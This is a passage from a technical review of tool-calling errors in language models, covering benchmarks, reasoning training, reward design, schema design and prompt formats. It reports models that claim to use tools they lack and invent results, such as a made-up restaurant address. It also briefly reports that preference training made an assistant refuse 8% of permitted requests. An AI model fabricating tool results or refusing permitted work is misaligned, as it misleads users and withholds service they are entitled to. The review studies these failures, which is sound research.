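Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish model sizes. Even a capable model can have a specific weakness. On unfamiliar tools in *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 8.7 errors per task from missing required arguments at the second of four difficulty levels. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged none at that level and 0.3 at the hardest. But on FuncBenchGen's simpler schemas, GPT-5 almost never supplied the wrong number of inputs.

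### Size and declining to call

On BFCL's irrelevance items, where no offered function fits the request, the smallest model can score best. Guo, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning*, report these scores for Qwen3 with its thinking mode off:

| Model | Correct non-live calls | Makes a call when one is needed | Makes no call when no tool fits |
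|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 56.7% | 66.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.3% | 100% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9% | 94.4% | 71.4% |

Guo and colleagues explain that the 0.6B model rejects a wide range of requests, and in the table it rejects a third of those that needed a call, so it isn't a better judge of which requests its tools can serve. BFCL's checker probably also treats some malformed calls as no call, which would help a model that writes many of them. The scores in the third column are all multiples of one eighteenth, so that category seems to have only 18 items, with a single item separating 100% from 94.4%.

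Qwen3 8B declines more often than Qwen3 4B, and other comparisons of mid-sized models tend to show the same pattern. *AuditKIT* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on the first 100 questions of five BFCL categories. The two did about equally well when a call was needed, and the 14B model declined irrelevant requests more often, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Xu and colleagues found a clearer trend when they trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 14B on the same 5,000 examples. Larger models made fewer unsuitable calls and fewer calls overall. By contrast, *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests ordinary questions rather than tool calls, shows that abstention improves little from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and 405B.

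As with Akash and Gupta's uneven curve for undeclared names, a developer can't assume that the next size up will fix the problem.

### The Reasoning Trap

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often create them through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, or through distillation, which trains one model on another's reasoning. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training makes models more likely to act as if they have a tool they lack.

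The SimpleToolHalluBench benchmark has two tests for each of 296 tools. In one, the model has no tools, and the user asks for a specific tool by name. In the other, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the only tool available is irrelevant, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both cases, the correct response is that the right tool is unavailable. DeepSeek-R1 judges the responses and counts a failure if the model claims to have the tool, uses it, tries to create one, or simply answers the question.

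Yin and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning versions, and two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode off and on. These are the failure rates:

| Models compared | No tool: ordinary | No tool: reasoning | Irrelevant tool: ordinary | Irrelevant tool: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and R1 distillation | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and R1 distillation | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
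| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct and thinking versions | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct and thinking versions | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (671B) | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, instruct and thinking versions (1T) | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

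The reasoning version does worse in all 16 comparisons. Some of the differences are small. With no tool, for instance, Qwen3-8B failed 12 times with thinking off and 16 times with it on, which could easily be due to chance. But all 16 differences would rarely go in the same direction by chance.

The largest increases are harder to interpret. DeepSeek built its distilled 7B model from the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in the comparison, so some of the rise from 34.8% to 74.3% may come from the different starting point. Turning thinking on and off in Qwen3 is a cleaner test because the model's weights stay the same. In that test, only the increase from 36.2% to 56.8% is too large to attribute to chance.

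The effect also appears in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's largest models, so it isn't limited to small ones. The ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B have almost the same failure rates, although the second is nearly 60 times larger. All the models are open and date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current commercial models.

None of these figures measures how often models make undeclared calls. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to look up a restaurant with the tool `get_restaurant_address`, the model wrote that it would use the tool and then gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville". The address was false, but the reply contained no tool call for a harness to reject. If the shop's assistant invented a delivery date in the same way, the validator would log no error.

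Naming the missing tool probably also raises the failure rate, because it suggests that the tool exists, and customers rarely ask for a function by name. The irrelevant-tool test avoids this, but every model fails it more often, though its prompt tells the model that it has tools and shows it how to call them. The test's published failure rate combines out-of-scope calls to the calculator, undeclared calls to a weather tool and made-up forecasts. On BFCL and *MCP-Bench*, where most requests have a suitable tool, undeclared calls made up at most about 4% of calls.

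### Why reasoning training may discourage declining

To see how the problem develops, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that the model can solve with the tools provided. The model's failure rates on SimpleToolHalluBench rose as its reward rose. To check whether this was because the model had learned a habit of calling tools, they repeated the experiment with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools, and the failure rates rose again.

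They then trained a version that called tools directly, without thinking first, using the same tasks and reward. The table also includes their two attempts to repair the thinking version:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Fails with no tool | Fails with an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
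| Trained to think, then call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Thinking version with an explicit instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Thinking version with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is more closely linked to the increase than reinforcement learning is. But the thinking version also learned the task much better, raising its reward by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the non-thinking version, so its higher failure rate could partly reflect how much the training changed it. A fairer comparison would use the thinking version from the point in training where its reward reached 0.28. If it already failed far more than 41.4% of the time at that point, the reasoning step would be the more likely cause.

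After training, the model was worse at reporting that a tool was missing, but a general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this. Its score on IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, where the needed tools are present, rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

The evidence from inside the model is less clear. The mathematics training changed the model's internal activity much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, where it stayed close to the original. The SynTool training changed activity by similar amounts on both, so a disruption confined to tool requests can't be the whole explanation.

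*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) offers a simpler explanation based on the reward. A GSM8K answer is rewarded only if it contains the right number. A wrong guess and "I don't know" both get no reward, but a guess is sometimes right, so training favours guessing. The same reasoning applies to SynTool, where every task has a solution and a model never gains by declining. *AbstentionBench* followed Llama 3.1 8B through successive stages of training, and its results fit this account. Most of the improvement in abstention came from example answers and preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reduced it.

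If Ravikumar is right, mixing in tasks with a missing tool and rewarding the model for saying the tool is missing should prevent much of the damage. Yin and colleagues didn't test this and only tried to repair the model afterwards, first by instructing it not to use tools that weren't explicitly provided. When no tool was available, this instruction reduced failures from 90.2% to 87.5%, a difference of eight responses out of 296 that could be due to chance.

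Their other remedy was preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. These pairs trained the model to call the tool when it was present rather than refuse, and to say when it was missing rather than invent a result. This undid 62% of the increase in failures with no tool, but the model also lost almost half the reward it had gained. Yin and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one model and two remedies.

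Rewarding only the final result can also make a model call tools more often than it needs to. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average number of turns with a tool call from 2.2 to 6.8, and a 3B model's tool use rose even more sharply. If each of these turns has one call and 1% of calls fail independently, the 7B model's increase alone raises the chance of at least one failure per task from 2.2% to 6.6%.

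### Rewards that penalise bad calls

A reward can also penalise the bad calls themselves. Ronacher's explanation for the invented keys in newer Claude models, that a forgiving harness let them pass during training, would be a case of a reward that failed to do so. Liu's ToolRLA was designed to tell different mistakes apart. It scores each attempt at a task, which may include several calls, as follows:

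reward = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance

The format score is 1 if the JSON is readable, the field names and tool names are right and the model has written its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Correctness is itself a product:

correctness = valid names × share of required tools called × accuracy of arguments

Suppose a refund requires one tool to look up the order and another to pay the customer. A model that calls both with an argument accuracy of 0.5 scores 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it calls the undeclared `refund_order`, the first factor is 0, so the score is 0 however accurate the arguments are. If Liu had added the three parts instead, accurate arguments could have made up for an undeclared tool name.

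The efficiency score starts at 1 and falls with every step beyond the shortest known solution, reaching 0 when the attempt takes twice as many steps. The compliance score is −10 if the assistant breaks a financial rule, for instance by guaranteeing a return, and 0 otherwise. An otherwise perfect attempt that breaks a rule therefore scores about −7, which is lower than any attempt that breaks no rules.

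Liu tested Qwen3-14B on an internal set of 500 requests after different kinds of training:

| Training | Tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 40% |
| Example solutions only | 38% | 68% |
| Plus reinforcement learning that rewards only success | 21% | 82% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with correctness scores added | 22% | 80% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with correctness scores multiplied | 15% | 88% |
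| The multiplied version, plus preference training | 14% | 91% |

Rewarding only success cut tool errors from 38% to 21%, which seems to contradict *The Reasoning Trap*, probably because the tasks differ. Most of Liu's requests can be solved with the available tools, and a bad call makes success less likely, so the reward indirectly discourages bad calls. All of Yin and colleagues' test requests are impossible. ToolRLA's more detailed reward doesn't directly teach a model to decline either, because its formula divides by the number of required tools and is therefore undefined when no tools are required.

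Calls to undeclared tools fell from about 8%, measured after training on example solutions, to under 1%. Liu credits three measures: the prompt lists every valid tool at each step, the harness returns an error and the list of valid names when the model calls an unknown tool, and about 5% of the example solutions show a model recovering from such an error. Liu reports only their combined effect, so each measure's share is unknown. The model had presumably already learned from the recovery examples when its rate was 8%, so the error message and the reinforcement learning would explain most of the drop.

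In a sample of 200 failed requests, 9% involved an invented tool name and 39% involved a wrong value. The 9% is a share of failed requests, so it doesn't contradict the rate of under 1% measured across calls.

Liu used the final preference training mainly to stop the assistant from breaking financial rules in subtler ways, such as implying a recommendation. At first, it also made the assistant refuse 8% of requests unnecessarily. Liu reduced this to 1.5% by adding about 300 pairs in which the helpful answer ranked above an overcautious one and strengthening a setting that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

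### Training models to decline

Early tool-calling datasets taught models to call tools but rarely to decline. To train its 1B and 7B models, *APIGen* (2024) added examples in which no tool fitted or a required value was missing. *Hammer* (2024) reported that as small models got better at choosing a function from a list, they became worse at noticing when none fitted.

Hammer's developers took 7,500 examples from a set of 60,000, removed the correct function from each and replaced the answer with an empty list, so any call is wrong, however plausible the remaining functions look. They also used function masking, which replaces the names of functions and arguments with random strings during training, so the model has to use their descriptions instead of relying on familiar names.

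Xu and colleagues also introduced their reliability alignment in 2024, ranking a correct call first, asking for different tools or talking to the user second, and an unsuitable call last. They trained on 10,000 tasks, replacing the tools in 3,000 and hiding a needed value in another 3,000.

In the first version, Xu and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had already trained on tool use. The share of bad calls fell from 91.1% to zero when the tools didn't match the task, but calls with invented values fell only from 47.9% to 46.6% when the user had left out a value. This training had little effect on schema failures because badly formatted calls were already rare, at 1.8% or less.

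The order of training mattered. Training on example answers alone reduced bad calls with unmatched tools to 0.2%, but preference training alone left them at 77.2%. A model that has never output a request for different tools will rarely output one while its trainers collect responses to compare, so preference training has few good examples to reinforce.

In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues reduced the overall rate of unsuitable calls from 50.8% to 14.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49.2% to 17.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates include repeated calls and made-up values, and almost two thirds of the benchmark's tasks lack a suitable tool or a needed value. With StepTool, an earlier method that rewards each useful step, Llama's rate was 52.9%. Xu and colleagues' models also completed more tasks reliably, which suggests that a model can decline more often without losing ability.

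The benefit was smaller on APIBench, a separate set of programming interfaces that the models hadn't trained on. When Llama was given the right interface, its rate of unsuitable calls fell by 26% to 59%, depending on the subset, compared with 71% on the main benchmark.

Fine-tuning can reduce unnecessary calls and missed calls at the same time. In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, the untuned 9B model made unexpected calls in 14 of 120 cases, and the tuned one made none. At 2.6B, tuning reduced missed calls from 60 to 12. Wrong arguments were the most common remaining error.

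The same training can also have opposite effects on models of different sizes. Guo and colleagues trained one model to rewrite requests so that a second model would get them wrong, then trained the second model on the rewritten requests. After two rounds, Qwen3-0.6B's share of correct non-live calls rose from 56.7% to 69.1%, but its irrelevance score fell from 90.4% to 75.1%. Qwen3-4B's irrelevance score rose from 62.2% to 72.8%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 71.4% to 69.8%. For a very small model, the choice of data can matter most. A 500M-parameter model in *HobbyLM* (2026) went from declining 15.3% of irrelevant requests to declining 90.7% after its developer added multi-turn examples.

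Tool training can also make a model keep to one format for its calls. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) asks models for JSON that includes several steps of reasoning. Watt-tool-8B, a model specialised for tool use, chose tools better than any other open model tested, but it matched the required format only 5.5% of the time because it left out the reasoning and wrote only the tools and their arguments. The general-purpose GLM-4-9B matched the format 97.6% of the time, but its score for choosing tools was less than half of Watt-tool-8B's.

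## Effects of prompts, schema design and conversation history

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the tool declaration, the instructions and the earlier conversation. Of these, the way a declaration groups actions into tools has the largest measured effect. Some models complete more than three quarters of tasks when every action has its own tool, but almost none when the same actions share one tool. Reordering arguments or removing descriptions usually has a much smaller effect. The effect of long tool lists varies widely between models.

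### The same actions under different schemas

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote tool declarations without changing what the tools could do. They started with 168 actions in 12 domains, such as home heating and car navigation, and 2,748 tasks that need one to six calls each. They produced 31 equivalent versions of the original declaration, which they call native. Software translates each call back into a native action, and they checked that correct calls under every version lead to the same final state. If a model does worse under one version than another, the schema is responsible, because the task hasn't changed.

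In the native version, the heating domain has 13 tools. A call that sets the upstairs thermostat looks like this:

```json
{"name": "set_thermostat",
 "arguments": {"zone": "upstairs", "mode": "heat", "temperature": 21}}
```

In the fully merged version, each domain has only one tool. The model names the action in an `operation` argument and adds the action's name to every other argument:

```json
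{"name": "execute",
 "arguments": {"operation": "set_thermostat",
               "set_thermostat::zone": "upstairs",
               "set_thermostat::mode": "heat",
               "set_thermostat::temperature": 21}}
```

Other versions split a tool into several, rename it, remove its description or pack its arguments into an extra object. A few spread one action over several calls. In the transaction version, setting the thermostat takes five calls: one to open the change, three to write the zone, mode and temperature, and one to commit it. In the schema discovery version, the model must request a list of actions and their arguments before it can use any action.

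A task succeeds only if the executed actions match the expected ones exactly. When a call breaks the schema, the harness rejects it and returns an error, so the model can try again. Nine open models ran all 32 versions. GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which the researchers treat as closed models, ran 13 of them.

### How much the schema matters

Depending on the schema, success ranged from complete failure to 97%. For the nine open models, merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered success by a median of 19 points, according to Liu and colleagues, although their figures for individual models have a median of 17. They also tried two other ways of passing arguments to the merged tool. The nested form puts them in a general `arguments` object next to `operation`. The union form has no `operation`, and the model chooses an action by filling in that action's own object. The last three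 columns show the change from native success, in percentage points:

| Model | Native success | Merged, as above | Merged, nested | Merged, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | −22 | −41 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
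| Gemma 4 12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83% | −4 | −61 | −6 |

No merged form works for every model. The union form barely hurts Gemma but severely degrades the performance of both Qwen3 models. Every model, including the newest, loses at least 19 points with the nested form. Developers are likely to choose the nested form when exposing many functions through one general "run this action" tool, because common protocols such as MCP use the same structure.

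Each closed model's success rate varied by 32 points across the 13 versions, and both did worst on versions that showed them the actions of all 12 domains at once. Most of the older open models did worst on versions that spread an action over several calls. Qwen3-4B completed 28% of tasks in the transaction version and 7% with schema discovery.

If a developer has to merge tools, putting related actions together helps. With all 168 actions in 12 merged tools, Llama 3.1 8B completed 60% of tasks when each tool covered one domain and 14% when the groups were random. The tools had neutral names such as `group_01` in both cases, so the difference came from the grouping.

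Splitting tools did little harm, as did most changes to a single tool's appearance. Packing arguments into an extra object, removing descriptions and reordering arguments each changed success by at most 4 points for all nine open models. But these tools had informative names. On BFCL, whose tools depend more on their descriptions, removing the descriptions lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 23 points.

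In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues found that moving a policy rule from the system prompt to the description of the tool it governs had no effect on average. Replacing one lookup with a chain of three cut exact success by 86 points. This suggests that a shop may be much safer with one tool that finds an order by the customer's name and the item than with separate tools for finding the customer, the customer's orders and the item.

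### Right action, wrong form

A failed task in the merged version doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose the wrong action. It may have called `set_thermostat` directly, with the right values, when the only declared tool was `execute`. Liu and colleagues call this a schema-form failure. To measure it, they compared success when the harness rejects such calls with success when it executes the action the model evidently meant:

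| Model | Native tools | Merged tool, invalid calls rejected | Gain when the harness executes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 69 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 38 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 36% | 24 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 55% | 15 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79% | 0% | At most 2 points |

Nearly all the points Qwen3-30B-A3B lost were due to formatting errors. Gemma scored almost as low because, when given any merged tool, it kept retrying or asking for clarification until it ran out of turns. A harness that was more lenient about format would recover most of Qwen's lost points but not Gemma's.

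The harness rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls in the merged version, usually because the model had called a native name. Such undeclared calls make up at most about 4% of calls in ordinary benchmarks. The merged declaration probably makes them more likely because it lists the native names as values of `operation` and repeats them in the arguments, so the model can mistake an option for a tool without having to invent a name.

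Rejecting invalid calls and letting the model retry sometimes works better than executing the intended action. For Qwen2.5-14B, with one merged tool per domain and all 12 tools available, the success rate was 13 points higher with rejection and retry. An error message gives the model another chance to revise the whole call, including its values.

Other versions led to failures that a lenient harness can't repair. In the transaction version, models wrote to transactions they had never opened or forgot to commit them. In the schema discovery version, they mostly carried out the right actions with wrong values and got no error. Rules in code labeled the failures, and for the kinds of failure that could be compared, the labels matched the majority of three language models in 77% of cases. The labels are good enough for comparing totals but less reliable for diagnosing a single run.

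Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of existing benchmarks. On 200 BFCL multi-turn tasks, merging tools cut Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73% to 6%, although the same model had lost only one point on their own tasks. In the BFCL runs, the harness dropped invalid calls without an error message or a retry. This missing feedback may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ, but models can't be expected to recover as they did in the main test when a harness silently discards bad calls.

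### Instructions, forced calls and training

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B. One was a sentence or two in the prompt explaining the version's calling convention, such as putting the action's name in `operation`. Another used constrained decoding to force the first response to contain a valid call, leaving later responses free. They also trained the model on 2,000 requests, either with example solutions or with reinforcement learning, using only the native version or a mix of seven versions. The changes are in percentage points:

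| Version | Before | Instruction | Forced first call | Examples, native | Examples, mixed | Reinforcement, native | Reinforcement, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77% | – | 0 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +28 | +29 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28% | +6 | −11 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | +45 | +2 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it works when the model is missing a simple convention. General instructions have done much less. Yin et al. and Alam et al. found that telling models to use only the tools or parameters provided barely changed failure rates. A developer with an unusual schema should probably explain how to write a call instead of just telling the model to follow the schema.

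Forcing a valid first call raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success from 7% to 74% in the merged version, and Gemma's from 0% to 50%. But it lowered Qwen3-4B's success by 11 points on transactions and Qwen3.5-4B's by 12 points in the merged version. Every task in this test needs a call, but with real customers, a forced first call would prevent the model from asking a question first.

Reinforcement learning on the mix gave the largest gains and didn't harm performance on the native version. Training on example solutions was less dependable, with native success ranging from 42% to 84% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

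Liu and colleagues conclude that training improves performance on a version of the tools only if the training data includes that version. One of their own results is an exception. Training on example transactions alone raised success on the merged version from 37% to 75%, though the model had seen no merged tools. Their broader transfer tests support the conclusion better. In one, training on examples of seven schema changes raised success by 14.6 points on those changes and 8.8 points on new combinations of them, but lowered it by 2.4 points on entirely new kinds of change. On existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning on the mix of versions raised scores by about 3 points on versions used in training and 0.3 points on others.

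One of their experiments is also relevant to Ronacher's theory that Claude learned to add stray fields from a forgiving harness. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the transaction version, some in an environment that rejected invalid calls and one in an environment that executed the intended action instead. The copies trained with rejections reached 49% on schema discovery, which they hadn't trained on, whether or not the rejections included an explanation. The copy trained in the forgiving environment reached 8%, about the same as the untrained model. This fits the theory, but each figure comes from a single run, and the test didn't count invented fields. Another copy was trained with rejections but rewarded only for exact success, with no separate penalty for breaking the protocol. It reached 11%, so rejection alone may not be enough.

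Testing a schema on isolated calls can be misleading. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol in 97% of simple one-action tests but completed only 28% of the real tasks. Ranking the schema versions on about 100 real tasks each gave a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from the full set, compared with 0.57 for the simple tests. A shop choosing between two schema versions would learn more from running 100 past customer requests than from checking that each tool can be called.

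### Names that suit the model

Changing only the names can help small models. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, start from the idea that a model falls back on names it met in training when the declared ones are unfamiliar. Their method, PA-Tool, shows the model a tool's description and asks it to propose a name 32 times. It then scores each proposal by the number of similar ones:

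score of a name = number of other proposals within edit distance 0.2 × L

Here L is the length of the longest proposal, and edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. If the longest proposal has 15 characters, names up to three edits apart count as similar. The name with the highest score replaces the original, and the harness keeps a dictionary to translate it back. PA-Tool renames parameters in the same way.

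On the MetaTool benchmark, renaming cut Llama 3.1 8B's calls to plausible but non-existent tools by 80%. On RoTBench, the same model's accuracy in choosing a tool rose from 58.1% to 68.6%, or 11 more correct answers out of 105. Llama 3.2 3B's score for recognising that no tool was suitable rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. A few scores fell, including Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on tasks that need several tools.

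The benefit was smaller in full conversations. In τ-bench's retail domain, Llama 3.1 8B's naming errors fell from 115 to 98 and its task completion rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%, so most of its failures evidently had other causes.

Much of the gain seems to come from replacing obscure names with descriptive ones. PA-Tool renamed `Figlet`, a program that draws text in large letters, to `ascii_converter`. Names written by two people with software experience worked almost as well for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 69.3% with them and 70.4% with PA-Tool's names on the MetaTool tasks with similar tools. A developer can therefore try clearer names by hand before generating any. Constrained decoding helped more than renaming in at least one case. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool choice score on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, while PA-Tool raised it to 55.2%.

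Larger models depend less on names. When Liu and colleagues replaced names with strings such as `fn_1748c5` but kept the descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B's success halved, while the other eight models changed by at most 3 points. Lee and colleagues also found smaller average gains for large models, though GPT-4.1 mini improved by 12.1 points on tasks with several tools.

### Prompt format and native calling

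The wording around the tools can also determine whether a parser accepts a call. Under the weights that EvalScope lists, BFCL V4's prompt-format test does not count toward the overall score, so a model could rank high even if a small format change broke many of its calls.

*Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) examined how instructions extracted from example solutions change BFCL scores. For some models, a short reminder of the expected format raised accuracy more than the full instructions did. Many items went from right to wrong because the model changed the names of the fields around the call, as it would by writing `function` instead of `name`. An apparent gain or loss in tool-calling skill can therefore be a change in how the model formats the call.

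In tests without tools, the requested format can greatly affect whether a model's output can be parsed. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked Phi-4 for JSON, 85.3% of its answers began with a code fence and only 2.8% could be parsed. The format barely affected Qwen2.5-72B. On BFCL, where Yeats and colleagues used a different prompt and parser, the parser could not read only 7.1% of Phi-4's outputs. The tasks also differ, but a model's rate of malformed calls depends on the format and the parser.

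In native function calling, the developer passes the declaration through the provider's interface or the model's own template. Albayaydh and colleagues report in a review that, on BFCL items with multiple calls, models averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls in native mode and 21 with plain prompts. They attribute these figures to Patil and colleagues' BFCL paper but don't give the number of items, so the figures can't be converted into rates. The figures also cover only how many calls a model made, not whether each call fitted its schema.

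*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* tested models with plain prompts and in native mode. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B scored higher with plain prompts throughout. GPT-5 nano also did better with plain prompts on single-turn tasks, but much better in native mode on multi-turn ones. The researchers attribute its lower single-turn score in native mode at least partly to simple mathematics questions that it answered without calling a tool, which BFCL marks as wrong. In Iyer's test, by contrast, invented names were about eleven times as common with plain JSON as through the interface.

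A third option is to let the model call tools by writing a program. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, this matched or beat native JSON calls for 11 of 14 models on 309 BFCL items, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%. But GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, because it wrote line breaks as the two characters `\n` and its programs wouldn't run. Code also avoided a limit on the number of calls in one response. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call when a task needed up to 70 at once, but failed a quarter of the tasks that needed 72 and all of those that needed 100. With code, it made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with both JSON and code.

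*Natural Language Tools* (2025) lets models choose tools in ordinary language. Across ten models and 6,400 trials in customer service and mental health, accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with this method. Other software must then turn the choice into a call, so the problem of producing a well-formed call remains, but outside the model.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that comparisons between models depended more on prompt wording when the models had tools. Native calling removed this extra sensitivity on questions about molecules, but not on questions about graphs. A developer who compares models using only one prompt may therefore choose a model that would not do best with other prompts.

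### More declared tools

A longer declaration gives the model more text to read and more names to confuse. In Liu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 71% when it was shown all 168 tools instead of the 13 to 18 in the task's domain.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, 14 recent commercial models scored only 2.3 points lower on average when the declaration grew from just the needed functions to 128. Ten models did slightly worse and four did slightly better. Each condition had only 31 items, so one item is worth 3.2 points. When models instead had to look for tool descriptions in a file system, the larger collection lowered their scores by 32 points on average, so a plain list was a much safer way to present 128 tools.

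Much longer lists can do more damage. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, ran 250 tasks with real tools, first declaring only the tool servers each task needed, then more than 220 tools, then more than 550, whose descriptions took up about 140,000 tokens. These are the success rates for some of the models:

| Model | Needed servers only | 220+ tools | 550+ tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
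| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6% | 52.1% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.8% | 32.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.7% | 18.9% | Not tested |

Qwen3-235B did better with 220 tools than with the minimum, probably because the extra tools offered other ways to solve a task, as Lei and colleagues suggest. Both models that ran with 550 tools then lost about 20 points. The models all date from 2025. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many calls broke a schema.

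In the same test, GPT-5's reported score fell from 68.1% to 23.4% with 220 tools, but Lei and colleagues switched it from native calling to plain prompts at that point, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of tools. The published scores for GPT-4o with 220 tools and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 550 are identical to the decimal at every level of difficulty, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

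Adding a few tools similar to the ones needed has little effect on accuracy on easy problems. *ToolMATH* (2026) added five such distractors to the tools needed for mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed at 99.2% for GPT-5 and fell from 98.4% to 97.8% for Claude 4.6 and from 57.9% to 55.3% for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-5 called a tool on only about 5% of the problems, compared with about two thirds for Claude, so its score provides almost no evidence of how it handles distractors.

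### Longer conversations

Studies of long conversations mostly measure task completion rather than schema violations. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history. The agents failed mainly because they lost track of the goal and repeated useless steps, which can happen even when every call follows its schema.

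A longer context alone sometimes makes little difference. BFCL's long-context category adds a lot of irrelevant data to multi-turn tasks. In *PROOF-Gen*, Gemma 4 E4B scored 17.2% on the basic tasks and 15.0% on the long-context ones, and Qwen3-4B scored 30.0% and 28.3%. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

The content of the history may matter more. In one version of RoTBench, the model sees two earlier turns, which may include a failed call with wrong parameters. With the original tool names, Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of choosing the right tool fell from 83.3% in single-turn cases to 64.3% in these multi-turn ones, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 58.1% to 42.8%. Judging from the percentages, the multi-turn set seems to have only 70 cases, against 105 for the single-turn set, so some of the drop may come from harder questions. Ronacher's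 edits also suggest that history matters, since fresh requests never triggered the invented fields and removing Claude's earlier reasoning halved their rate.

Models can also copy the wrong tool names from earlier calls. While building their benchmark tests, Liu and colleagues found that if the history contained native tool names, models used them in the next turn, even though the current declaration used different ones. They avoided this by showing each model its own earlier calls in the current form. Dograh's voice agents had the same problem when they moved to a stage with different tools.

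This creates a trade-off for harnesses that change their tool declarations during a task. In Liu and colleagues' smaller experiment, listing only the tools allowed at each moment raised Qwen3-4B's success by 8.8 points. A shop could likewise hide `issue_refund` until the assistant has looked up the order. But if the shop hides the tool again after the refund, the earlier call stays in the history, and the model may copy it.

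## Same model, different serving software

The same model can make only valid tool calls on one hosting service, while more than a quarter of its tool-calling responses fail validation on another. The best evidence comes from tests of Kimi K2 in which its developer, Moonshot AI, sent the same requests to its own service and to other services that host the model. Chat templates, parsers and missing constrained decoding explain much of the difference, so a published failure rate for an open model reflects both the model and its serving software.

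### Moonshot's test of its hosts

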